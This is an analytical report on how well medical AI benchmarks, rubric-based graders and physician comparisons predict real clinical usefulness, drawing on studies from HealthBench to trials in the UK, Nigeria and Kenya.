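### HealthBench Professional and the physicians' score

HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, has 525 tasks based on what clinicians ask of a chatbot. The tasks cover patient-care consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations and took part in several stages of scoring. OpenAI deliberately made the set difficult, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. About a third of the examples come from doctors who were trying to expose the models' weaknesses, and the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5.

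OpenAI also asked physicians to write answers, with unlimited time and access to the web.

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

GPT-5.4's written answers met more of the weighted criteria than the physicians' did, but this doesn't mean that physicians get 56% of their cases wrong. A physician who writes a short, correct reply loses points for everything it leaves out, including things the physician knows but considers unnecessary. On the original HealthBench, physicians without AI help scored only 13%, according to Inspect Evals. Physicians who could work from the answers of OpenAI's April 2025 models scored 48%, about the same as the models themselves at 49%. That jump is too large to reflect medical knowledge alone, and some of it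 probably comes from having a long draft to start from.

If the published figures include the length adjustment, it would slightly favour physicians who write short answers. On HealthBench Professional, the adjustment adds 2.9 points to a 1,000-character answer and at most 5.9 points to any answer.

OpenAI built the test, chose the tasks and sells the leading product, which raises the possibility of bias towards its models, but the selection of tasks may instead put them at a disadvantage. Conversations that doctors designed to defeat a chatbot are probably harder for chatbots than for physicians, so the model's lead could be larger than 4.4 points on ordinary requests. But the same selection exaggerates progress between models. If OpenAI kept the tasks on which its earlier models failed, later models will look better partly because they fail on different tasks.

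The criteria are a more serious concern. OpenAI worked with hundreds of medical advisers on ChatGPT for Clinicians, and the company's idea of a good answer may have shaped both the product and the rubrics. The physicians who wrote the comparison answers were not prepared to match that idea. If the rubrics reward a habit that OpenAI trains into its models, such as listing alternatives or stating uncertainty at length, the models have an advantage unrelated to medical judgement. GPT-5.4 scores 10.9 points higher in ChatGPT for Clinicians than it does alone, which is more than twice the lead that GPT-5.4 alone has over the physicians. According to The Decoder, it is unclear how much of that difference comes from the product and how much from the way OpenAI built the benchmark.

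Some evidence suggests that the test isn't merely tuned to OpenAI's models. OpenAI has published the tasks, and in NAVER's test, which used no length adjustment, Claude Opus 5 scored 69.2 with thinking. OpenAI also found that gains on HealthBench Professional predicted gains on its other internal tests much better than gains on the older versions did. This would be useful evidence of convergent validity, but the system card doesn't include the data. Neither result helps validate the comparison to physicians. Physicians with no connection to OpenAI could test that comparison by rating both sets of answers without knowing who wrote them, for a random sample of real requests instead of the difficult ones.

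### Rubrics for research questions

Research answers pose the same problem as medical advice, since a plan for an experiment can be good in several ways. OpenAI's FrontierScience, released in December 2025, includes 60 research tasks written by scientists, each with a rubric worth 10 points. An answer passes if it earns at least 7. This threshold limits how much an answer's strengths can make up for its failures, but an answer can still pass after missing a 3-point step on which its whole conclusion depends. The pass rate also can't be compared with an average rubric score, because a model that earned 6 points on every task would average 60% and pass none.

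*ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the cost of hiring experts to write every rubric by using survey articles, in which researchers summarise the literature on a topic. A language model turns sections of these articles into questions and writes criteria for the answers, some from the survey and some from its own knowledge. It then removes duplicates and keeps the eight most important criteria. The dataset has 21,400 questions in 75 fields, with about 160,000 criteria.

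One question is how the frequency of terms in a model's training data influences its numerical reasoning when the prompt contains only a few worked examples. One criterion is whether the answer mentions a particular finding from a 2022 paper, and another is whether it discusses experiments on the subject. The grader rates each criterion from 0 (not covered) to 4 (completely covered), and the score is the average coverage. Because the grader can give partial credit, a single verdict matters less than in HealthBench. But the score measures only coverage, so a false statement doesn't lower it unless it affects one of the criteria.

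Yifei and colleagues asked 31 researchers, nearly all doctoral students, to check the benchmark's material. The reviewers judged that 87% of the criteria deserved at least a sentence in an answer, but they expected leaving a criterion out to make the answer worse in only about 70% of cases. A system could therefore lose points for omissions that a specialist wouldn't mind. The reviewers' fields also match the benchmark's poorly. Fifteen worked on language processing and six on computer vision, while the largest share of the questions, about 7,500, comes from health sciences and medicine.

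The best of 18 systems, Perplexity's deep research tool, covered 75% of the criteria on average. It fully met fewer than 11% of the criteria that asked for a specific citation, compared with 48% of those about limitations. Missing a key paper is a real fault in a literature review, but a survey cites only some of the many papers that could support a point. A criterion that names one of them gives no credit to an answer that cites a different sound study.

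## How far graders can be trusted

If a grader misjudges whether answers meet the criteria, its scores can't be trusted, however well the experts wrote the rubric. Researchers usually test a grader by comparing its verdicts with physicians'. A newer method is to put known errors into answers and check whether the score falls.

### Measuring agreement with macro-F1

Simple agreement has the same weakness as accuracy when one verdict is much more common than the other. Physicians who marked HealthBench answers judged 77% of criteria to be met, so a grader that always said "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. Macro-F1 gives the two verdicts equal weight. For "met", the F1 score is

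F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c),

where a is the number of times the grader and the physician both said "met", b the number of times only the grader did, and c the number of times only the physician did. The F1 score for "not met" works the same way, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

Over 100 verdicts, the grader that always returns "met" has a = 77, b = 23 and c = 0, which gives an F1 of 154/177, or 0.87. Its F1 for "not met" is 0 because it never returns that verdict, so its macro-F1 is about 0.44. A grader that returned "met" at random 77% of the time would get 0.50, and a perfect one would get 1.

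### Why physicians disagree

In February 2026, Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts that 186 physicians had given on HealthBench answers. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and 94% of cases had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed 22.5% of the time. Two people who each said "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree about 35% of the time, so the physicians did better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

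Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points. Differences in how hard the criteria were to meet explained 15.8% of the variance. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%.

That last figure overstates the disagreement because it includes real differences between answers. Grades would vary even if physicians always agreed, since good answers meet criteria that bad ones fail. The variance among physicians grading the same answer is half the rate at which two physicians disagree, or about 0.11, and the total variance is 0.18. Disagreement about the same answer therefore accounts for roughly 60% of the variance, which is still the largest part.

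In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Borgohain and Mariathas used these labels to compare disagreement rates across 8,526 cases.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases in dispute | Odds of a dispute, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| True medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 (95% CI 0.82–1.25) |
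| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 (95% CI 2.13–3.06) |

Physicians can apparently agree on how an answer should handle a question that medicine hasn't settled. They disagree more when the user leaves out something important, perhaps because one physician accepts general advice while another wants the model to ask a question first. Benchmark developers could fill in the missing details, but the labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement would probably remain. Real patients also leave things out, so a benchmark without such conversations would represent them less well.

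Some of the disagreement may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent. No physician marked the same case twice, so the data can't show how much. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reread breast biopsy slides they had already diagnosed. For slides with atypical cells, they repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Agreement is not accuracy

GPT-4.1, HealthBench's original grader, has a macro-F1 of 0.709 when its grades are compared with physicians' grades. Physicians' agreement with each other ranges from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with a physician about as well as a second physician would, which is a reasonable argument for using it where physicians would cost too much.

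A grader can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other and still give wrong verdicts. If a criterion has a correct verdict, then whenever two physicians disagree, one of them is wrong. They can also agree on a mistake. Suppose an answer contains a subtle error that only three in ten physicians notice. Two physicians will give the same verdict 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while a grader that never notices the error, and so is always wrong, will agree with a physician 70% of the time.

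Similar levels of agreement can also hide a difference in strictness. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark from Alibaba, has 30 equally weighted criteria for each case. Two groups of physicians, 135 in all, independently marked 11 models' answers to 250 cases, and the average macro-F1 between the groups was 0.772. GPT-5.1 had similar agreement with each group, at 0.779 and 0.738, but it marked only 36.9% of criteria as met, while the physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. Replacing the physicians with GPT-5.1 would therefore lower the average score by 14 to 17 percentage points.

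Rankings are less sensitive to a change of grader. Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate the physicians' verdicts. When this model and GPT-5.1 each graded the full benchmark, four of their top five models were the same.

### Comparing graders on different benchmarks

Many earlier graders gave each answer a single overall mark. To test whether rubrics are an improvement, Yan and colleagues had two physicians mark answers to 50 LiveMedBench cases against 292 rubric criteria. Scores from a model that used the rubrics correlated with the physicians' scores at 0.54, compared with 0.26 for a model that gave a single overall judgement. The overall judgements were skewed upwards and favoured long answers.

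The advantage of rubric marking over overall judgement is plausible but uncertain. With 50 cases, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at about 0.31 to 0.71 for rubric marking and −0.02 to 0.50 for overall judgement. The physicians had also used the rubrics, which probably favours the rubric-based grader. On individual criteria, that grader had a macro-F1 of 0.76, well below the 0.89 between the two physicians.

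Med Evidence Bench is designed to make each verdict easier to check. Its physicians linked every criterion that states a medical claim to a passage in a guideline, textbook or similar source, and checked that the passage applied to the patient. A reader who doubts a criterion can read its source, and if a guideline changes, the developers can find the criteria that depend on it. Zhao and colleagues compared the benchmark's automated grader with the majority vote of three physicians on 1,296 verdicts and obtained a macro-F1 of 0.930.

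| Benchmark | Grader | Grader against physicians | Physicians against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | 0.709 | 0.57–0.73, by theme |
| LiveMedBench | GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| ClinConsensus | GPT-5.1 | 0.738 and 0.779 | 0.772 |
| ClinConsensus | Trained Qwen3-8B | 0.808 and 0.844 | 0.772 |
| Med Evidence Bench | Its own grader | 0.930 | 0.904 |

The scores in the grader column come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the graders. GPT-4.1 appears twice with different results for this reason. Checking whether an answer calculated an index correctly is easier than judging whether it gave suitable advice. Even within Med Evidence Bench, the grader's macro-F1 was 0.968 for calculations and 0.848 for applying evidence to the patient, which was also where the physicians agreed least.

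The share of criteria that answers meet also affects macro-F1. A grader that gives the right verdict on 90% of met criteria and 90% of unmet ones has a macro-F1 of 0.90 if half the criteria are met. If 90% are met, its macro-F1 falls to 0.79, because half the criteria it marks as unmet are in fact met. Macro-F1 can also vary with the model that wrote the answers. In ClinConsensus, the macro-F1 between the two groups of physicians was 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2's answers and 0.706 for Kimi K2.5's, although the cases and criteria were identical. Zhao and colleagues used answers from only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and compared the grader with a majority vote, which reduces the effect of individual physicians' mistakes.

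It is safer to compare a grader with physicians on the same task. By that standard, the graders of HealthBench and Med Evidence Bench come close to physicians, but the LiveMedBench grader doesn't. The trained ClinConsensus grader agrees with each of two groups of physicians more closely than the groups agree with each other, but this result may overstate how well it grades. It was trained on answers from 12 models and tested on answers from 11, which add up to the 23 models whose answers the physicians marked on the same 250 cases. The grader had therefore probably seen the test cases and their criteria during training, though not the test answers.

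### Putting known errors into answers

All these studies take physicians' verdicts as the standard and the criteria as given. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), Farrow, Li and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested the whole procedure by making answers worse in a known way. OpenAI's o3 first answered questions from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. For each answer, two other models then selected the types of error that could fit from a list of 13, which included a wrong dose, an invented study and a failure to send someone for urgent care. If both selected a type, another model, which did not see the rubric, inserted one error of that type and left the rest of the answer alone.

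A program checked the size of each edit. For a wrong dose, for example, the edit could remove at most six tokens and add at most six. Another model checked that the error was of the intended type, could affect diagnosis or treatment, and read naturally. Failed edits were retried once. This produced 6,344 pairs of answers, and a grader marked both answers in each pair against the benchmark's own rubric.

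Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80% of reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers agreed on 69% of pairs. Most disagreements were over errors that add unjustified confidence or urgency, such as an invented study supporting a true claim.

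| Benchmark | Score fell | Score stayed the same | Score rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

The score did not fall in about 69% of HealthBench pairs, 84% of LiveMedBench pairs and 93% of HealthBench Professional pairs. HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven in the HealthBench sample, so an error has fewer chances to affect a verdict.

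Even the share of pairs whose score fell overstates how often the error lowered the score, because scores can also change when the grader is inconsistent. When Farrow and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the HealthBench pairs again, the outcome changed for 13% of them. If inconsistency lowers scores as often as it raises them, and if it caused most of the rises, the error itself lowered the score in only about 20% of HealthBench pairs (31.1% that fell minus 11.2% that rose) and about 3% of HealthBench Professional pairs.

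Using a different grader helps somewhat. Farrow and colleagues had three models grade the same 2,039 HealthBench pairs, this time with errors that DeepSeek-V3.2 had inserted.

| Grader | Score fell | Score stayed the same | Score rose | Fell minus rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 59.9% | 9.3% | 21.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8% | 51.6% | 8.6% | 31.2 points |
| GLM 5.2 | 40.9% | 42.0% | 17.2% | 23.7 points |

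The score did not fall in 69% of pairs with GPT-4.1, 60% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 59% with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. GLM 5.2 and Gemini differed more in how often they preferred the worse answer. All three graders gave the same outcome for only 38% of pairs, and a majority vote among them lowered the score in 34%.

The errors inserted in the experiment may differ from the mistakes models make naturally, and nobody checked that the original answers were free of errors. The results also depend on which model wrote the answer. Scores fell more often, in 47% of pairs, when the original came from OpenBioLLM-70B, a much weaker medical model that writes shorter answers. Errors in long answers were less likely to lower the score, which is a concern because the stronger models in the experiment wrote longer answers.

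### Why a checklist can miss a false statement

One inserted error concerned a child with an ear infection. The original answer suggested "pain/fever medicine (like acetaminophen or ibuprofen)", and the altered one suggested aspirin, which in children can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness. Both versions would meet a criterion such as "recommends pain relief". To separate them, the rubric would need a criterion about aspirin or about which drugs are safe for children.

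In the scoring formula, a false statement lowers the score only if it makes the answer fail a positive criterion or meet a negative one. Experts write most criteria before seeing the model's answers. They can list the main things a good answer should include, but there are too many possible wrong drugs, doses and thresholds to list. Farrow and colleagues had three models identify which question-specific criteria concerned each inserted error, and the models found none for 66% of the errors.

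| Error inserted into HealthBench answers | Reviews that judged it could change care | Score fell | No specific criterion concerned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to send the patient for care | 100% | 73% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 61% | 45% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 94% | 57% | 47% |
| Omitted step or safeguard | 94% | 34% | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 31% | 41% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 20% | 72% |
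| Invented evidence | 50% | 19% | 95% |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 16% | 88% |

The percentages for reviews are based on only 18 reviews per type of error. Even so, wrong doses and thresholds stand out, because every reviewer thought these errors could change a patient's care, yet they hardly changed the scores. An expert writing a rubric for a question about chest pain will naturally ask whether the answer sends the patient to hospital, but may not think to specify the blood pressure at which to start a drug.

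Wrong doses lowered the HealthBench score in 19.9% of pairs and raised it in 11.6%, a difference of about 8 percentage points. Suppose a model gives a wrong dose in one answer in ten, the marking catches a net 8% of these errors, and each one caught lowers the answer's score by 20 points. The model's average would fall by less than 0.2 points, too little to notice on a leaderboard.

Missing criteria are only part of the explanation. Even when a criterion did concern the error, the grader's verdict on it moved in the right direction only about 22 percentage points more often than in the wrong direction. Some of these criteria were only loosely relevant, because a criterion that mentioned a drug was counted as relevant to an error in its dose. Adding criteria doesn't solve the problem on its own. Questions with more criteria produced fewer ties, but the extra changes in score favoured the altered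 answer almost as often as the original.

### Attempts to catch the missed errors

Graders are more accurate when the criteria state the correct facts than when they are general. Farrow and colleagues showed this with 490 pairs of true and false answers from MedHallu, a set of questions based on medical research. Under a general rubric, with criteria such as "the response must be medically accurate", GPT-4.1 scored the true answer higher in 71% of pairs, but the smaller Qwen3-14B did so in only 47%. Qwen3-14B reached 75% under a rubric with specific facts, which supplied the medical knowledge it would otherwise have needed. But the models that wrote those rubrics had seen the research findings behind each question, so they knew which facts to include. The linked evidence in Med Evidence Bench could help its grader in a similar way, though only with errors that its physicians anticipated.

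Another approach is to add a criterion for each type of error, such as "the model cites a study, statistic or guideline that is fictional". With these criteria, GPT-4.1 flagged 91% of answers with invented evidence, but only 31% of those with a wrong dose and 17% of those with a wrong threshold. The 91% also doesn't show that GPT-4.1 can tell invented studies from real ones. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 still called the studies fabricated in 29 answers, often because the date seemed to be in the future. It made the same mistake with 8 of 10 older studies.

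A grader with access to a search engine can rely less on memory. The researchers took 380 HealthBench pairs whose two answers had tied, had GPT-4.1 break each answer into about 32 claims, and checked the claims against search results. The checks flagged the inserted error in about 78% of pairs, but they also flagged the corresponding passage in 55% of the original answers. Some of those passages may also have been wrong, but nobody checked, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

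## Whether scores predict results with patients and clinicians

Better graders would make scores measure a model's answers more accurately. But an answer helps a patient only if somebody understands it and acts on it, so the fourth premise, that competence carries over to practice, needs evidence from outside the test. In some studies, models diagnose simulated or past cases. In others, clinicians rate answers or treatment plans that a model has written or influenced. Few studies follow patients to see whether they get better. Success with simulated cases is encouraging, but a trial with members of the public showed that it can disappear once people have to use the model.

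### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) describes a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford also led the review of 445 benchmarks.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about symptoms that people might have at home, such as a student's sudden, severe headache. They revised each scenario until they agreed which of five actions, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, was best. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve. The researchers combined these lists into an answer key and gave credit to anyone who named at least one condition on it.

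Participants imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios each. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a model that searches the web before it answers), or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

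| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of the three | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot did better at naming a condition. Their odds of success were 1.76 times those of chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If chatbot users succeeded a third of the time, for example, the control group would have succeeded about 47% of the time. The four groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. Overall, 43% of these choices were right, and people tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

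The fall from 95% to about 34% was on the more lenient of the two measures, naming the disease. Where to seek help matters more to a patient, and the models were wrong about that almost half the time even without a user. Llama 3's users did not choose significantly worse than Llama 3 did alone. The models themselves therefore account for some of the poor results on this decision.

### Where the conversations went wrong

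The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their results with the full scenario. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only 7 of these participants supplied more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

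The models also made mistakes. Two gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. Another recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, Australia's emergency number.

Bean and colleagues describe one pair of conversations as an extreme case of inconsistency. Two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario meant bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other, who had also mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, to seek emergency care. A doctor would also give that detail great weight, but would probably have asked about it, and the other symptoms were alarming enough without it.

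Participants also dropped some of the models' correct suggestions when they gave their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were on the list, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than they would have at random.

All three models date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current chatbots. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on benchmarks but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better. Without users, the models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could help only a little. Newer models could help users more by asking about missing symptoms and making clear which suggestion is most likely.

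### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in the ten scenarios. For each scenario, they compared each model's score on the related questions with its users' accuracy. The model's score was higher in all 30 comparisons for conditions and in 26 of 30 for courses of action. The scores were largely uncorrelated with the users' accuracy, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored under 20%.

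The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the size of the gap. Some conditions had few questions, with 6 on tinnitus and 10 on bleeding around the brain. At 80% accuracy, the standard error on six questions is about 16 points, which is enough noise to hide a real link. Also, the comparison only tests whether a model's users do better on the topics where the model scores well. A hospital or health service choosing a chatbot needs to know whether users of higher-scoring models do better, and three models are too few to answer that.

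Simulated patients, which would be a convenient substitute for human testers, did much better than the human participants and varied much less. The researchers had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, who consulted each of the three models ten times about each scenario. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of the 300 conversations and chose the right action in 57%. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or none did.

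For choosing a course of action, real people scored only 2 to 3 points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For identifying conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated. Simulated patients read the whole scenario and report it in orderly sentences, so they rarely make the omissions that misled the models in the trial.

### Dividing the loss between benchmark and user

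Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the trial's data to estimate where the 61 points between 95% and 34% were lost. They write the gap as

R_D(f) − R_B(f) = Σ Γₐ,

where R_B(f) is the performance of model f on the benchmark, R_D(f) is its performance in use, and Γₐ is the change that comes from dropping assumption a. The benchmark assumes that a doctor writes the case, that the model gets it in one message, and that the model's answer is the final decision. Raman and colleagues dropped these assumptions one at a time.

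| What is scored | Relevant condition named | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to a doctor-written case | 95% | – |
| Model's answer to a single message in a patient's words | 83% | 12 |
| Model's answers over a whole conversation | 64% | 19 |
| Patient's own final answer | 34% | 30 |

The losses of 12 and 19 points both appear in the text of conversations, so a better benchmark could measure them. Its developers would test models on real patients' messages instead of tidy summaries. They could give a recorded first message to any model, but whole conversations are harder to reuse because the patient would have responded differently to another model's replies. Developers can replace the patient with a simulator, but the Oxford simulators predicted human results poorly.

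The last 30 points depend on what people do with the advice. In *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, a shorter account of the work, Raman and colleagues describe a model that correctly diagnoses appendicitis for a patient who dismisses the diagnosis. The model's answers would not show whether the patient dismissed it, so somebody has to observe people's decisions. Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could address only about half the gap.

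Part of the 30-point loss is probably visible in the text after all. The 64% counts every conversation in which the model mentioned a relevant condition, even if most of its other suggestions were wrong. If a benchmark scored only the model's leading suggestion, the figure would be lower, and some of the loss attributed here to the patient would be attributed to the model instead. The 64% is also slightly lower than the 66% to 73% that Bean and colleagues counted in the same trial, so the boundary between the last two losses is approximate.

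The split also depends on the order in which the assumptions are dropped, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge. If a doctor-written case spread over a whole conversation scored 90%, starting with the conversation would attribute 5 points of the loss to it and 26 to the patient's wording, though the total loss would still be 31 points. Incomplete wording and conversation interact because a follow-up question helps little if the first message already contained everything.

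Counting the patient's decision first could change the conclusion that the gap divides into halves. Patients ended up right in at most about 53% (34/64) of the conversations in which the model was right. If they had seen the model's answers to the doctor-written cases and kept the right ones at that rate, they would have scored about 50%. Their decisions would then account for about 45 points of the gap, and wording and conversation for only 16. The calculation is rough because some patients name a relevant condition without the model's help, but it shows that attributing "about half" of the drop from 95% to 34% to each part depends on the order in which the steps are counted.

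### Health workers in Nigeria and Kenya

Raman and colleagues cite four studies as evidence that models do worse in practice than on benchmarks. Only two of these, the Oxford trial and a study of health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, observed people using a model. In the other two, Hager and colleagues tested models on hospital records, and Tiller and colleagues (2026) audited the accuracy, references and readability of chatbots' answers.

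In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), community health workers with a three-year diploma examined patients and wrote care plans. A language model commented on each plan, and the worker could then revise it. A physician at the clinic then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. The physician later judged the worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. The study covered 660 visits between January and May 2025, but because of a software error, the researchers could use the physicians' judgements only from the last 491.

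The health workers said the tool helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the physicians who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the model's feedback lowered that by only 0.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval, from a 4-point reduction to a 2-point increase). The feedback reduced the share of plans with missing medicines or care instructions by 2 to 3 points each, but it added tests that the physicians considered useless. It may also have prevented a few of the most harmful plans, although that result was borderline significant.

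For 59 patients, academic physicians from Kano judged the same pairs of plans from the written notes.

| Who judged the plans | Patients | Original plans with an error | Change after the model's feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians who examined the patients | 450 | 64% | −0.9 points |
| Physicians who examined the patients | 59 | 93% | −3.6 points |
| Academic physicians, from notes | 59 | 63% | −15.8 points |

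Only the academic physicians' result is statistically significant. The researchers had chosen the 59 patients partly because the first physician expected great harm from the original plan, which explains the 93%. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academic physicians had more training and may have understood the long-term risks better, while the clinic's physicians had met the patients and may have doubted that they would follow a more aggressive treatment. The gap between the two groups is about 12 points, with a standard error of roughly 6.5, so it could be due to chance, but it is a reason for caution about benchmarks that rely on doctors reading text.

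Laboratory tests provided an objective check. After the feedback, workers ordered unnecessary malaria tests for 48% of patients, down from 52%. But unnecessary tests rose from 7% to 11% for urinary infections and from 8% to 13% for anaemia. The workers missed about as many cases of each disease as before.

The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a worker's plan away from the physician's as towards it. Workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but were barely better than chance at picking the useful ones. The model's advice was also limited to what the worker had noticed and written down. When the researchers gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians'.

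A larger study in Kenya was more favourable. Korom and colleagues (2025) examined 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a tool built on an OpenAI model that warned them of possible errors. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in whether they reported feeling better. Abaluck and colleagues point out that reviewing records can't account for information the clinician missed or chose not to write down. In their own study, reviewers of notes saw more improvement than physicians who had met the patients. The Kenyan result may still be right. Penda's clinicians used the tool to treat people, whereas the Nigerian workers wrote plans that nobody carried out, and a different tool could well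 be more useful to different users.

### Simulated consultations and past cases

AI's strongest results come from studies in which no patient or clinician uses it. In October 2026 *Science* published Microsoft's study of the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

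These gaps are far too large for sampling error to explain, since the standard error on 304 cases is about 2 points. Unlike in an exam, the system must also decide what to ask and which tests to order. A version designed to save money scored 81% on the complex cases at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with, so the accuracy did not depend on ordering every available test.

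The comparison with physicians is less fair on the complex cases than on the emergency cases, because generalists worked alone on problems that a hospital would normally send to specialists or a team, and the study included no specialists. The 33-point lead on emergency cases is therefore more relevant to ordinary practice than the 47-point lead on complex ones. The emergency cases come from MIMIC-IV-ED, a collection of real emergency department records (凤凰网, *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统*, 2026).

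That article also attributes much of the improvement to stronger underlying models, with the best results from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. General progress in models therefore carries over to simulated diagnosis, which partly supports the fourth premise. But a simulated patient answers every question accurately and in full, and the Oxford trial found that success with simulated patients did not predict success with people. A correct diagnosis is also only the start of treatment. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will independently evaluate the same patients. It has not given a start date.

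In another study in *Science*, from April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel gave an OpenAI reasoning model a series of tests, including real emergency cases from patients whom doctors had already treated. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a case in which the model, given a patient's medical records, correctly suggested that lupus had caused inflammation of the heart. Real records are closer to practice than exam cases, but hospital staff had already questioned and examined these patients and recorded their findings. The model's suggestions also came too late to affect anyone's care.

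### Clinicians' ratings of real questions

If exam scores predict anything useful, they should at least predict which answers clinicians prefer. *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (Oermann and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) allows a small test of this. The study compared three general models with two products built for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, on 500 MedQA questions and 500 HealthBench items. heise online's *Medicine* and EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* give the scores.

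| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% |

The study also used 100 questions that doctors at NYU Langone Health had put to a GPT model in their daily work. Twelve US clinicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written each one. All three general models again beat both clinical products.

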